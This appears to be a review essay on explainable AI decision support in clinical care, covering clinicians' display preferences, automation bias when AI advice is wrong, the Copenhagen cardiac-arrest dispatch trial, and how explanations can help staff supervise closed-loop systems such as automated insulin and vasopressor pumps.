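In interviews, clinicians mostly ask for less to read. *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (Clark, Wragg and colleagues, 2024) describes workshops with seven nurses and resident doctors from an intensive care unit in Bristol. The participants wanted a basic summary first, with more detail if they asked for it. They didn't want to click through several pages or open another program. They also wanted trends instead of isolated readings, and some suggested grouping problems by organ system because they already think through complicated patients that way.

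One doctor in the workshops said that a list of factors supporting a patient's discharge would be easier to trust than a repeated statement that the patient could go. Much of the discussion was about discharge from intensive care, which is rarely decided in minutes, and no consultants took part. The workshops are therefore better evidence of what annoys staff about hospital software than of what they need in an emergency.

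A larger group had similar preferences. Brown and colleagues had 39 nurses and physicians compare attributions, counterfactuals and rules, and 77% wanted attributions to show only the top few features. Of those who answered about rules, 84% wanted a short list of conditions. But 46% also wanted to see several types of explanation together, which would lengthen the display. The survey took 48 minutes on average, and 23 of the 62 people who started it never submitted it. Those who dropped out may well have had the least time for explanations, so the figures could overstate how much clinicians on a busy ward want to see.

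*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how long explanations take to read. Ten clinicians in Pavia, half from emergency medicine and half from infectious diseases, reviewed models that predicted whether Covid-19 patients needed a hospital bed. They saw a SHAP chart, a small decision tree that approximated the model for patients like the current one, and a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the variables depend on each other. Two of the clinicians thought aloud while they worked. Both spent an average of 17 seconds on the SHAP chart, 20 to 30 on the network and more than 30 on the tree.

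Reading all three would therefore take over a minute, close to the 80 seconds that doctors in Nagendran and colleagues' simulation spent on a whole prescribing case. Talking aloud probably slowed the Pavia clinicians down, and two people are too few to establish a typical reading time. Still, a doctor seems unlikely to have time for several explanations when making an urgent decision.

SHAP was the favourite overall, but the specialties differed. Infectious disease doctors chose it for 72% of their cases, while emergency doctors chose it for 44% and the tree for 36%. The emergency doctor who thought aloud liked the tree because it resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use. The tree was also the slowest of the three to read.

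Clinicians can like an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions. The Pavia clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions, although the researchers had deliberately made half of them wrong.

People can also prefer a display that they understand less well, so choosing one by popularity can lead to more misreading. In 2026, researchers compared three SHAP displays for a model that predicts whether an intensive care patient will need a breathing tube within the next hour. The displays were a heat map that combined the patient's hourly measurements with their effect on the risk, a bar chart, and a force plot, which shows inputs pushing the risk up or down. About 55% of the 206 people surveyed preferred the heat map, and it also got the highest ratings for usefulness and ease of use. But respondents answered only 76% of the comprehension questions about it correctly, compared with 90% for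 the bar chart and 92% for the force plot.

People may have liked the heat map because it put the measurements and the reasons in one place. They saw it only briefly in the survey and might read it better with practice. But on a night shift, the reader may be a locum who has never seen it.

Favourable opinions are also easy to obtain. Of the 31 evaluations that Gambetti and colleagues reviewed, 20 found that clinicians viewed the explanations positively, 11 found neutral views and none found negative views. Clinicians' opinions can't help a hospital choose between designs if every design is rated acceptable.

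### Display rules for urgent use

These findings suggest some rules for a display that a clinician has to read in seconds. Most of these rules are based on what clinicians say they want.

| Rule | Basis | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Start with one line that gives the risk and up to three reasons, with detail on request | Workshop requests and the preference for short lists | Preference only |
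| Put the explanation in the record that staff already have open | Workshop requests | Preference only |
| Show each reason as a measurement, with its trend | Workshop requests and the popularity of the heat map | People understood the combined heat map less well than simpler charts |
| Put the reasons in clinical language | An experiment with 63 clinicians on predicting blood needs for surgery | Higher trust, satisfaction and acceptance |
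| Mark missing or old measurements on the first line | The unmeasured lactate in the sepsis example | An inference from that example |

The experiment on blood needs described by Gambetti and colleagues comes closest to properly testing a display rule. Clinicians saw the prediction alone, with a SHAP chart, or with a SHAP chart and a clinical explanation. They trusted and accepted the last version most, though higher acceptance is a benefit only when the advice is right. That version was also the longest, so the result doesn't support keeping displays short.

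Zhu and colleagues also recommend showing the overall risk trend and the top three factors first, and revealing the rest on request or when the software detects something unusual. They proposed this after their study and did not test it. A fair test would compare the short version with the full display and with an alert that has no explanation, under a time limit and with realistic interruptions. Researchers would measure how often people took the right action and how tired they felt.

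For the man with possible sepsis, the first line might read "Sepsis risk 62%: lactate 4.4, mean pressure 62, pulse 112". A nurse can read that in a few seconds and compare it with what she sees at the bedside. If she wants the temperature or the earlier lactate results, she can open the next layer.

A short line can also hide the clue that something is wrong. If the software had filled in a normal value for an unmeasured lactate, a first line listing only the three factors that raised his risk would correctly show his pulse, blood pressure and temperature, but not the false lactate value. A nurse would have to click to see that value, and a nurse in a hurry would have no particular reason to. The missing test therefore belongs on the first line, even if it replaces one of the three reasons.

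## Do explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice under time pressure?

An explanation that a nurse can read in seconds still has to help her decide when to follow the system and when to overrule it. Measuring appropriate reliance therefore requires two rates: the share of right advice that clinicians accept and the share of wrong advice that they reject. The second rate is close to c in the earlier formula for uncaught errors, where c is the share of unsafe recommendations that somebody catches in time.

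### How a better average can hide more accepted errors

In a hypothetical example, a system makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. One group of clinicians sees the advice alone, and a similar group sees it with explanations.

| | Advice alone | Advice with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 72 of 80 (90%) | 78 of 80 (97.5%) |
| Wrong advice rejected | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
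| Correct decisions | 80 | 82 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 12 | 16 |

The explanations made clinicians more willing to agree with advice and worse at telling good advice from bad. Without explanations, they accepted 90% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice, a gap of 30 percentage points. With explanations, the gap shrank to 17.5 points. Clinicians accepted wrong advice for four more patients, but correct decisions still rose from 80 to 82, so a researcher who reported only accuracy would conclude that explanations helped.

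Accuracy also depends on how often the system is right:

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

Here p is the share of advice that is right, a is the share of right advice that clinicians accept, and r is the share of wrong advice that they reject. In the example, explanations raise a by 7.5 points and lower r by 20 points, so accuracy improves only if the system is right more than about 73% of the time. The same explanations would look helpful in a trial where 80% of the advice is right and harmful in one where 50% is. Researchers often choose the share of right advice in a trial.

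The two kinds of mistake may also do different amounts of harm. With explanations, clinicians reject right advice for six fewer patients but accept wrong advice for four more. Patients are worse off overall if accepting wrong advice does more than 1.5 times as much harm as rejecting right advice. That could easily be true when the wrong advice is to give more fluid to a patient who already has too much. With cardiac arrest alerts, however, ignoring a correct alert is usually far worse than responding to a false one.

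The table also slightly overstates how well the clinicians did, because it counts every rejection of wrong advice as a correct decision, even though a doctor could reject a bad dose and then choose another bad one.

### When the model is wrong on purpose

The most direct test so far is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), which recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their test results and chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They diagnosed two patients without AI and six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants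 to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

The explanations were heat maps on the X-rays. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age and presented it as a pneumonia model, so its heat map highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. A clinician who saw that the map highlighted the bones and not the lungs had a good reason to ignore the prediction.

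Without AI, participants were 73.0% accurate. The table shows the change from that baseline, in percentage points.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models lowered clinicians' performance by 11.3 points, and the heat maps recovered about 2.3 of those points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The maps may therefore have done slight harm, had no effect, or recovered more than half of the loss. Even at the favourable end of that range, clinicians would have done better with no AI.

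Clinicians have to guess from a heat map which findings affected the model's estimate, so a written explanation such as "age 84: strongly raises the estimate" might have better helped them reject wrong advice. It might also have made wrong advice more convincing, because old age does raise the risk of pneumonia and the explanation would seem medically sound.

Other experiments also found strong automation bias. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. The clinicians in Pavia agreed with 86% of predictions when half were wrong, so even if they accepted every right one, they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. The Pavia study had no comparison group without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations made this better or worse.

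One possible reason is that people treat any explanation as a sign that the advice is good. In a non-clinical experiment that Nagendran and colleagues cite, people moved their answers further towards the AI's when it gave an explanation, and by the same amount whether the explanation was good or poor. Such an effect would lead people to accept both right and wrong advice more often, as in the invented example.

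Researchers can test whether clinicians use the content of explanations by giving them false ones. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), the researchers shuffled the reasons for an insulin dose so that the contributions were matched to the wrong inputs. Experts checked that the shuffled reasons did not happen to describe a rare but plausible patient. Doctors then saw these reasons for ten cases without knowing that they were false. If doctors respond to false reasons as they do to real ones, they are not using what the explanation tells them. Ten cases are enough to try out the method, but a larger study would be worth running.

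### Prescribing in intensive care

In an experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for 16 patients, spending about 80 seconds on each case. For some patients they saw no advice. For others they saw the doses that other doctors had prescribed, a dose from an AI system, or the AI's dose with an explanation that ranked the inputs behind it.

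Compared with no advice, the AI's dose shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 mL an hour on its own and 85 mL an hour with an explanation. Vasopressor doses shifted by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in both conditions. Doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice.

At least the explanations did not push everyone further towards the AI. But nobody knows the best dose for these patients, so the experiment could measure persuasion but not appropriate reliance. The same average shift could result if explanations made doctors follow good doses more closely and bad doses less closely. Nagendran and colleagues also suggest that the recommended dose alone may already have persuaded everyone open to persuasion. Several participants commented that the listed inputs made no physiological sense, which may be another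 reason the explanations had little effect.

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) wrote the advice used in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* themselves, so they could sort it into safe and unsafe. They sent 38 intensive care physicians, one at a time, into a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluid and vasopressor. The physician then saw doses presented as an AI's, with four kinds of explanation, and prescribed again.

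Four of the six recommendations were safe. The other two were extreme, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The researchers also asked whether the physician would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones (about 44 of 152). The study's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that figure includes cases where the physician let the recommendation through and asked for a senior opinion, on the assumption that the senior would have stopped it.

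If these physicians faced the 100 invented recommendations, they would accept about 57 of the 80 right ones and reject about 17 of the 20 wrong ones. They would make roughly 73 correct decisions, fewer than either invented group, but would accept only three or four wrong recommendations, compared with 12 or 16 for those groups. For a drug that can do serious harm within minutes, a hospital should probably prefer these physicians, even though they make fewer correct decisions overall. Rejecting safe advice may also do little harm if the physician's own dose is safe.

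Physicians who reject a dose may still drift towards it. Festor and colleagues measured this with a formula:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

A doctor who first chooses 0.10, sees a recommendation of 0.30 and settles on 0.15 has an influence score of 0.25. Scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. Fluid doses shifted by an average of 40 mL an hour after unsafe advice and 80 after safe advice. Vasopressor doses shifted more after unsafe advice, by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. For the 70 kg man with possible sepsis, a shift of 0.08 would be 5.6 micrograms a minute. The minority of physicians who accepted the unsafe dose outright presumably account for some of that average. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for a second opinion.

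Every physician saw the explanations, so there is no comparison group to show whether they contributed to the 83%. Eye tracking gives some indirect evidence. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot, for 19 of the physicians. The AI screen received an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. For a single explanation, the averages were 94 and 75.

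The researchers found no clear sign that physicians turned to the explanations when the advice was unsafe. But the increase from 75 to 94 is about a quarter, and the researchers acknowledge that their sample was too small to tell such a difference from chance. The physicians also didn't look back at the monitor or the chart much more often after an unsafe recommendation. They may simply have seen that the dose was absurd. They rated the explanations as useful, with a high average of 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but their ratings did not match how much they had looked at the explanations.

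A bigger problem is that the explanations for each patient were identical in the safe and unsafe versions. A physician who suspected an unsafe dose and checked the explanation would have found the same reasons given for a safe one. The simulation is therefore good evidence that intensive care physicians catch most extreme doses when they have time, but it is a poor test of whether a well-made explanation would help them catch more. A hard limit in the software could also block extreme doses. Explanations would be more valuable for doses that are ordinary for other patients but wrong for this one, which the simulation did not include.

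### Gains from right advice

Several experiments with more encouraging results provide little evidence about how clinicians handle wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), for example, used only correct advice. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes people agree with it more will raise accuracy. In the invented example, the same design would show an improvement from 90% to 97.5% but miss the four extra errors.

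Explanations can also add very little once clinicians have the AI's answer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when the software also highlighted the parts of the scan that had influenced the prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

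Clinicians have much less time to act during surgery. In *Explainable machine-learning predictions for the prevention of hypoxaemia during surgery*, Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2018) describe Prescience, a system they built to predict hypoxaemia, or low blood oxygen, in patients under anaesthesia. It estimates the risk before the operation, updates it during the operation, and shows which factors raised or lowered it. Body mass index was an important factor before surgery. During surgery, the blood oxygen readings themselves contributed most, according to the University of Washington, where the researchers developed the system.

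To test Prescience, the researchers used a web interface to show anaesthetists recorded cases from operations that the model had not been trained on. Brotman Baty Institute's *Univ. of Washington researchers unveil Prescience, an AI system that predicts problems* reports that the system improved doctors' ability to identify hypoxaemia by 16% before surgery and 12% during it. These gains come from the prediction and its explanation together. They are also averages, like the 82 in the invented example, so they could hide a few cases in which doctors followed a wrong prediction.

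If the explanation mostly shows that a patient's oxygen is falling, it points to a number the anaesthetist is already watching. That makes the warning easy to check, but the explanation may add little. Wang, Song and Wang (2026) reviewed the field in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* and found that hospitals had still largely not adopted anaesthesia prediction models at the bedside, and that there was no standard way to evaluate the models' explanations.

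Advice from language models may be easier to check because it comes as an argument, as in the study of written radiology cases described earlier, but a clinician whose patient is deteriorating may read only the last line.

### Who was short of time?

Most of this evidence comes from people who were not in a hurry. Festor and colleagues put no time pressure on their physicians, and the 19 with usable eye tracking took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient. The researchers note that a simulation suite cannot fully reproduce the competing priorities of a real intensive care unit. The doctors in the prescribing experiment were quicker, but they were working through written cases, with no patient waiting for the dose.

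Testing whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice in an emergency requires wrong advice, a comparison with unexplained advice, and real or realistic time pressure. None of the main experiments has all three.

| Experiment | Known wrong advice | Compared with unexplained advice | Live emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prescribing cases, Nagendran and colleagues | No, the best dose is unknown | Yes | No |
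| Simulated ward, Festor and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Respiratory failure, Jabbour and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen | Yes, false alerts | No, the software gives no explanations | Yes |

Time pressure could change the results in either direction. A hurried doctor may skip the explanation, so that it neither helps nor harms. Or the doctor may see that there is an explanation, feel reassured and accept the advice without reading it. Busy doctors may also ignore the advice itself, and something like this seems to have happened in Copenhagen.

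### The cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

Emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen have software that analyses calls and shows an alert when it detects a possible cardiac arrest. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of the software on real calls. When it detected a possible arrest, the software showed the alert in about half of the calls, chosen at random, and hid it in the rest. The main comparison covered 654 calls in which a national registry later confirmed an arrest.

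Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests when they could see the alert (93.1%) and 304 of 336 when they could not (90.5%). The difference was not statistically significant, and the average time to recognition was about 1.7 minutes in both groups. The software's alert appeared roughly 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest. In the other 22 calls where dispatchers could see the alert, they missed an arrest that the software had correctly flagged.

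The trial was less able to find a benefit than its size suggests. Blomberg and colleagues designed it to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so the largest possible gain was 9.5 points. Dispatchers recognised only 77.5% of arrests across all the calls that the software processed, but the trial could include only the arrests that the software had flagged, which were probably the more obvious ones. If the gain of 2.6 points was real, dispatchers would recognise one more arrest for about every 38 flagged, which would be well worth having.

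Dispatchers had good reason to doubt the alerts, because more than four in five were false. Blomberg and colleagues estimate that if dispatchers had obeyed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances as part of a full cardiac arrest response. That is about 28 extra responses for each extra arrest, and 2.7% more ambulances overall. An ambulance service might reasonably accept that increase and tell dispatchers to treat every alert as an arrest until they had ruled one out. Dispatchers could follow that rule without an explanation for each alert.

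Experts disagree about whether explanations would have changed the result. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) listed the missing explanations as an ethical issue and a possible reason dispatchers did not comply. Amann and colleagues, whose team included two of the people who started the project, then worked through two possible futures for the software, one with explanations and one without.

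The argument for explanations is that a dispatcher who disagrees with an unexplained alert can only obey or ignore it. Amann and colleagues argue that software that gives only alerts does not really support a decision, because it gives the dispatcher nothing to reason with. If the software highlighted the words that triggered the alert, the dispatcher might notice that a phrase they had dismissed was important, or that the alert was based on something trivial. They could then combine the software's ability to detect cardiac arrests with their own ability to spot false alarms.

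The opposing view is that performance matters more than explanations. On this view, developers should prove that the software works for every Danish dialect and accent, including those of minorities, and design it to give no prediction when it cannot process the caller's speech. Dispatchers should learn its track record before they use it. Highlighted words might misrepresent how a neural network works, and the software is proprietary, which limits how it can be explained. Extra information can also make a wrong prediction harder to notice.

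Without explanations, however, dispatchers have little reason to act on the software's alerts until a trial has shown that it helps, and a trial can show that only if they act on the alerts. Amann and colleagues conclude that each system needs its own assessment. They add that if sound and easily understood explanations were available, there would be no valid argument against including them. That goes too far for emergency calls, because even a sound explanation takes time to read and could make dispatchers more likely to accept false alerts.

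Hildt (2025) points out in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* that no study has investigated why the dispatchers ignored the alerts. The lack of explanations could be the reason, but so could poor training or the false alerts. Each would need a different remedy. Blomberg and colleagues say they should have given dispatchers more education, and that the software needs to produce fewer false alerts.

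The protocol also has dispatchers check the alert by questioning the caller again, so they can do more than obey or ignore it. An explanation might still suggest a better question. If the software highlighted the word "snoring", the dispatcher could ask the caller to describe the breathing, because the gasps that sometimes follow a cardiac arrest can sound like snoring. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning calls to a plain alert, one with highlighted words, or one with a scripted question. The software's lead is only about 20 seconds, so an explanation that takes 10 seconds to read would use half of it.

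### Other ways to catch a wrong recommendation

Hospitals could try other ways to help clinicians reject wrong advice. One of the quickest to read is the model's confidence, shown as a number. A dispatcher might see a 90% chance of cardiac arrest for one caller and 20% for another, instead of the same alert for both. In the breast ultrasound experiment described earlier, people took longer over images when the model's confidence was low.

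A model's confidence figure is useful only if it falls when the model is likely to be wrong. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes how an expert group convened by the UK's medicines and devices regulator examined a neural network that predicted heart attacks from artificial patient records. The network showed 97% confidence in both a correct prediction and a wrong one. Only 43% of the patients it flagged as high risk actually were, so a clinician who trusted its confidence figures would have been worse off than one who never saw them.

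Developers can correct much of this by calibrating the model, but calibration works on average across many patients. It does not help with errors caused by information the model never received, such as an unmeasured lactate or visible leg swelling.

Clinicians can also commit to their own decision before they see the advice. They can then compare the two, and researchers can see who changed their mind. In a pilot study for the same expert group, eight clinicians assessed ten of the artificial patients, then saw the network's prediction, its explanation and its confidence. The network was right about eight patients and wrong about two, the same mix as in the invented example.

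At first, most of the clinicians were right about six of the ten patients. The network was right about the other four but wrong about two of those six. After seeing its output, most of the clinicians switched to its answer in five of these six disagreements. They therefore seem to have corrected four mistakes and made one new one, which would raise accuracy from 60% to 90%. They ended up accepting all eight right predictions and rejecting one of the two wrong ones, so deciding first did not stop them from abandoning a correct diagnosis.

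The pilot was very small and had no group that saw the prediction first, so it cannot show whether deciding first reduces automation bias. Neither can the simulated ward study, where physicians also prescribed before seeing the advice and then changed their prescription in 46% of cases. Deciding first also takes time, because the clinician has to do the whole assessment before getting any help. Clinicians have time for that when setting a dose for the next hour, but it makes little sense for an alert meant to reach them before they have noticed the problem.

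A second clinician is the oldest of these safeguards. In the simulation, physicians wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any advice. After seeing it, they wanted one more often when the advice was unsafe (57%) than when it was safe (36%). Juniors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and seniors in 28%. If every request had led to the right decision, the two groups would have stopped unsafe advice about equally often.

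A second opinion adds more when it is independent. If one doctor catches 60% of wrong recommendations and another independently catches 60% of the rest, together they catch 84%. If the second doctor reads the same chart and sees the same recommendation, they may miss the same errors, and the total could stay close to 60%. A hospital could ask the second doctor to choose a dose before seeing the software's recommendation.

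Colleagues can also talk a doctor into a mistake. In one unsafe case for each physician, the researcher playing the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind about whether to stop the AI's dose. Nearly all the physicians did not change their minds, but two junior doctors who had planned to stop an unsafe dose allowed it. A nurse who says the system has been very good lately could have the same effect on a tired doctor. At night, the senior doctor who could settle the matter may be with another patient, and a dispatcher with a caller on the line has no time to find someone to ask.

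## How can explanations help clinicians supervise closed-loop systems?

A dispatcher can ignore a cardiac arrest alert, and a doctor can reject a recommended dose, but a closed-loop system has usually changed the dose before anyone reads the explanation. The explanation comes too late to help a clinician accept or reject that change, though it might help them decide whether to let the system keep running.

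### How the loop works

Automated insulin delivery is a good example of a closed-loop system because its parts are easy to tell apart. It treats people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin, and engineers often call it an artificial pancreas.

1. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes.
2. Software estimates the patient's state from the readings, including where glucose is heading and how much of the earlier insulin has yet to act.
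3. A controller compares the estimate with a target and calculates a new insulin rate.
4. A pump delivers insulin at that rate.
5. The patient's glucose responds over the next few hours, while meals, exercise and illness also push it up or down.
6. The sensor measures the result, and the cycle starts again.

A very simple controller might use this rule:

insulin rate = usual rate + a × (glucose − target) + b × (rise in glucose per minute)

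The designers choose a and b, which set how strongly the pump reacts to a high reading and to a rising one.

The software needs an estimate because the sensor often measures something slightly different from what doctors want to control. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), gives the example of a newborn on oxygen. Doctors want to control the oxygen level in the baby's arteries, but they can't sample arterial blood continuously, so the machine relies on a light sensor on the skin. Such sensors can be less accurate when oxygen is low, which is when errors matter most.

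This kind of loop controls a measurement of the patient. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* distinguishes it from systems that control only themselves, such as a ventilator that holds the pressure in its own tubes steady. IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), the final draft of an amendment to the international standard for these controllers, also excludes an opioid pump that only stops when the patient's oxygen falls, but includes one that also restarts by itself when oxygen recovers.

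Some researchers use "closed loop" in a different sense. In *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* (2026), it means that a clinician corrects a model's inputs or outputs, or adjusts some of its internal settings, without retraining it. The machine does not treat the patient. The review found only 15 studies that met its criteria among 3,466 records. Both meanings can apply to one device. For example, a nurse can refine the software's input by entering a finger-prick result to correct a glucose sensor, and the pump then acts on that input.

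### What is in use and what is experimental

| Treatment | What the loop measures and adjusts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin delivery | Glucose under the skin; insulin rate | Routine use, mostly at home |
| Anaesthesia | Anaesthetic gas in exhaled breath; gas supply | On sale in some machines |
| Anaesthesia | Brain activity; rate of an intravenous drug | Mostly research |
| Ventilation | Blood oxygen or exhaled carbon dioxide; oxygen supply and breathing support | On sale in some ventilators |
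| Blood pressure | Arterial pressure; vasopressor or fluid rate | Mostly research |

Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2023) listed four families of insulin system with American or European approval, from Medtronic, Tandem, Omnipod and CamAPS, in *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*. Others have come on the market since. *Fully automated life support* describes an experiment that ran several loops at once in healthy pigs, which the researchers believe had not been done before.

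Learned models play a smaller part in these systems than the word "AI" suggests. Bagheri and colleagues say that all four insulin systems use some algorithm fitted to data, but their example, Tandem's Control-IQ, uses a simple linear regression to predict glucose 30 minutes ahead. A standard feedback formula then sets the dose. Research systems go further by predicting glucose with neural networks or choosing doses with reinforcement learning, the method behind the AI Clinician.

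A regression and a feedback formula are interpretable, so the software can display exactly how much each term added to the dose. A clinician supervising such a pump doesn't need SHAP and doesn't have to question whether the explanation matches the calculation. The problems with post-hoc explanations arise mainly in the research systems.

### From approving each step to noticing trouble

An insulin pump that recalculates its rate every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, while a recommender that suggests a dose every four hours gives a doctor six. No one could carefully approve each of the pump's decisions, yet *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, a review that includes brain-stimulation devices, warns that oversight has to be active and informed, more than a nominal approval step. The supervisor has to notice the rare occasions when they need to intervene, often with nothing prompting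 them to look.

Doing this takes what human factors researchers call situation awareness, which means seeing what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. Suppose the 58-year-old man with septic shock is on a pump that holds his mean arterial pressure at 70 mmHg. Over three hours, the pump raises his norepinephrine from 0.10 to 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute. A nurse who reads 70 on the monitor sees his pressure, but she understands it only if she knows that the dose has more than doubled to maintain it. To anticipate what comes next, she has to work out that if the trend continues, the pump will reach its maximum of 0.40 in another three hours, and his pressure will then probably fall.

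She would almost certainly have noticed this if she had been adjusting the pump by hand, because she would have made every increase herself. The FDA warns that a loop can keep a measurement steady while the patient deteriorates, so the alarm that would have alerted staff never sounds. Staff may therefore take longer to notice a patient's decline when the controller works well than when it works badly.

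The FDA also lists complacency among the hazards, meaning that people check a machine less often because they no longer expect it to be wrong. Reliability encourages this, because if a pump needs intervention on one shift in 200, a nurse who checks it carefully every time will find nothing wrong on the other 199. And if the machine always chooses the dose, staff may gradually lose the skill to choose it themselves, which they need when they have to take over.

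Supporters expect closed loops to free up clinicians' attention. *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems* describes the tasks they could take over as requiring a lot of attention but little complex work, which seems right for adjusting an infusion rate overnight. In *A qualitative study of clinician attitudes towards closed‐loop systems*, most participating diabetes clinicians in England expected more work, because patients would need training and staff would have more data to review in short appointments. They also worried that users would become less engaged over time. These views could both be right if closed loops reduce bedside work but add to the work of clinic staff.

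### What to show the person supervising

An explanation can provide different information at different moments. For the man on norepinephrine at three in the morning, a display might include the following.

| Content | Example | What the nurse could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated state and its uncertainty | Mean pressure 70, probably 66 to 74 | How far to trust the number |
| Reason for the last change | Dose raised from 0.24 to 0.25 because pressure dipped to 66 | Whether the cause fits what she sees |
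| Predicted course | Pressure steady; dose about 0.35 by 5:00 | That he is getting worse |
| Nearest limit | Maximum dose in about three hours | When to call a doctor |
| Handover | Automatic control off: pressure line disconnected. Dose held at 0.25 | What to do first |
| Record | Readings, doses and mode changes, with times | What happened, for whoever investigates later |

Uncertainty is hard to estimate correctly because some sensor errors don't make the signal noisy. When a loose cable produces a noisy signal, software can widen the range it displays. But if somebody has mounted the pressure sensor above the level of the patient's heart, the signal is clean and steady but wrong, and the display would show a narrow range around a false number.

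When two closed-loop controllers treat the same patient, the reason one gives for a change can be correct but omit the underlying cause. Anaesthetic drugs lower blood pressure, so if one controller deepens the patient's anaesthesia, the other may respond with more vasopressor. "Pressure low" is a faithful reason for the second change, but it doesn't show that the first change caused the low pressure. The FDA uses this pair of loops as an example of interactions that manufacturers should study. A supervisor would need to see both changes on one timeline.

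The predicted course may be the most useful item, because later measurements soon show whether it was right. If the software predicted a pressure of 70 after the last increase and measures 58, the patient, the line or the drug supply has changed in a way the model didn't predict. The software can make that comparison itself. *Closed-Loop Control for Fluid Resuscitation* recommends alerting the clinician when a patient does not respond to fluid as expected, much as an autopilot alerts a pilot to take over. Unlike a pilot at the controls, however, the nurse may be in another room with another patient.

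When a closed-loop system returns control to the nurse, the FDA recommends showing how much drug the device delivered in automatic mode, the recent vital signs, why the mode changed and how to fix the problem. I would put the fix first, because the nurse has to act as well as understand. She also has to enter her own actions into the system. If she gave an extra dose by hand, she has to enter it before automatic mode resumes, or the software will check its total-dose limits against the wrong amount.

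The 2020 amendment requires the equipment to be able to log at least the target, the controller's output, the measurement it controls and any other patient measurement it uses. It doesn't require a log of the software's version number or its estimate of the patient's state. An investigator looking into a learned controller would want both, because the same readings can produce a different dose after an update.

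### A glucose sensor that reads high

In this invented case, a woman with type 1 diabetes is asleep on a surgical ward with her insulin pump in automatic mode. Her glucose is steady at the target of 110 mg/dL, and she needs 1.0 unit of insulin an hour. At 2:00 her sensor develops a fault, and its readings climb by 3 mg/dL a minute while her blood glucose stays the same.

The pump uses the simple rule given earlier, with a = 0.01 and b = 0.2. By 2:40 the sensor reads 230, so the rate is:

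1.0 + 0.01 × (230 − 110) + 0.2 × 3 = 2.8 units an hour

She has now received 0.8 units more than she needed. If each unit eventually lowers her glucose by 40 mg/dL, she is heading for about 78, near the bottom of the normal range. Suppose the reading then stays at 230 for another hour. The pump will deliver a further 1.2 surplus units, and she will be heading for about 30, low enough to cause a seizure or coma. Much of the fall would come later, because the insulin goes on acting for hours. (The sums ignore her body's own defences against low glucose.)

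A basic display at 2:40 would show a glucose of 230 and an insulin rate of 2.8. A nurse glancing at it would see a high reading and a pump treating it. A fuller display might read: "Insulin raised from 1.0 to 2.8. Cause: sensor glucose up 120 in 40 minutes. No food or glucose drip recorded. Last finger-prick check 21:00."

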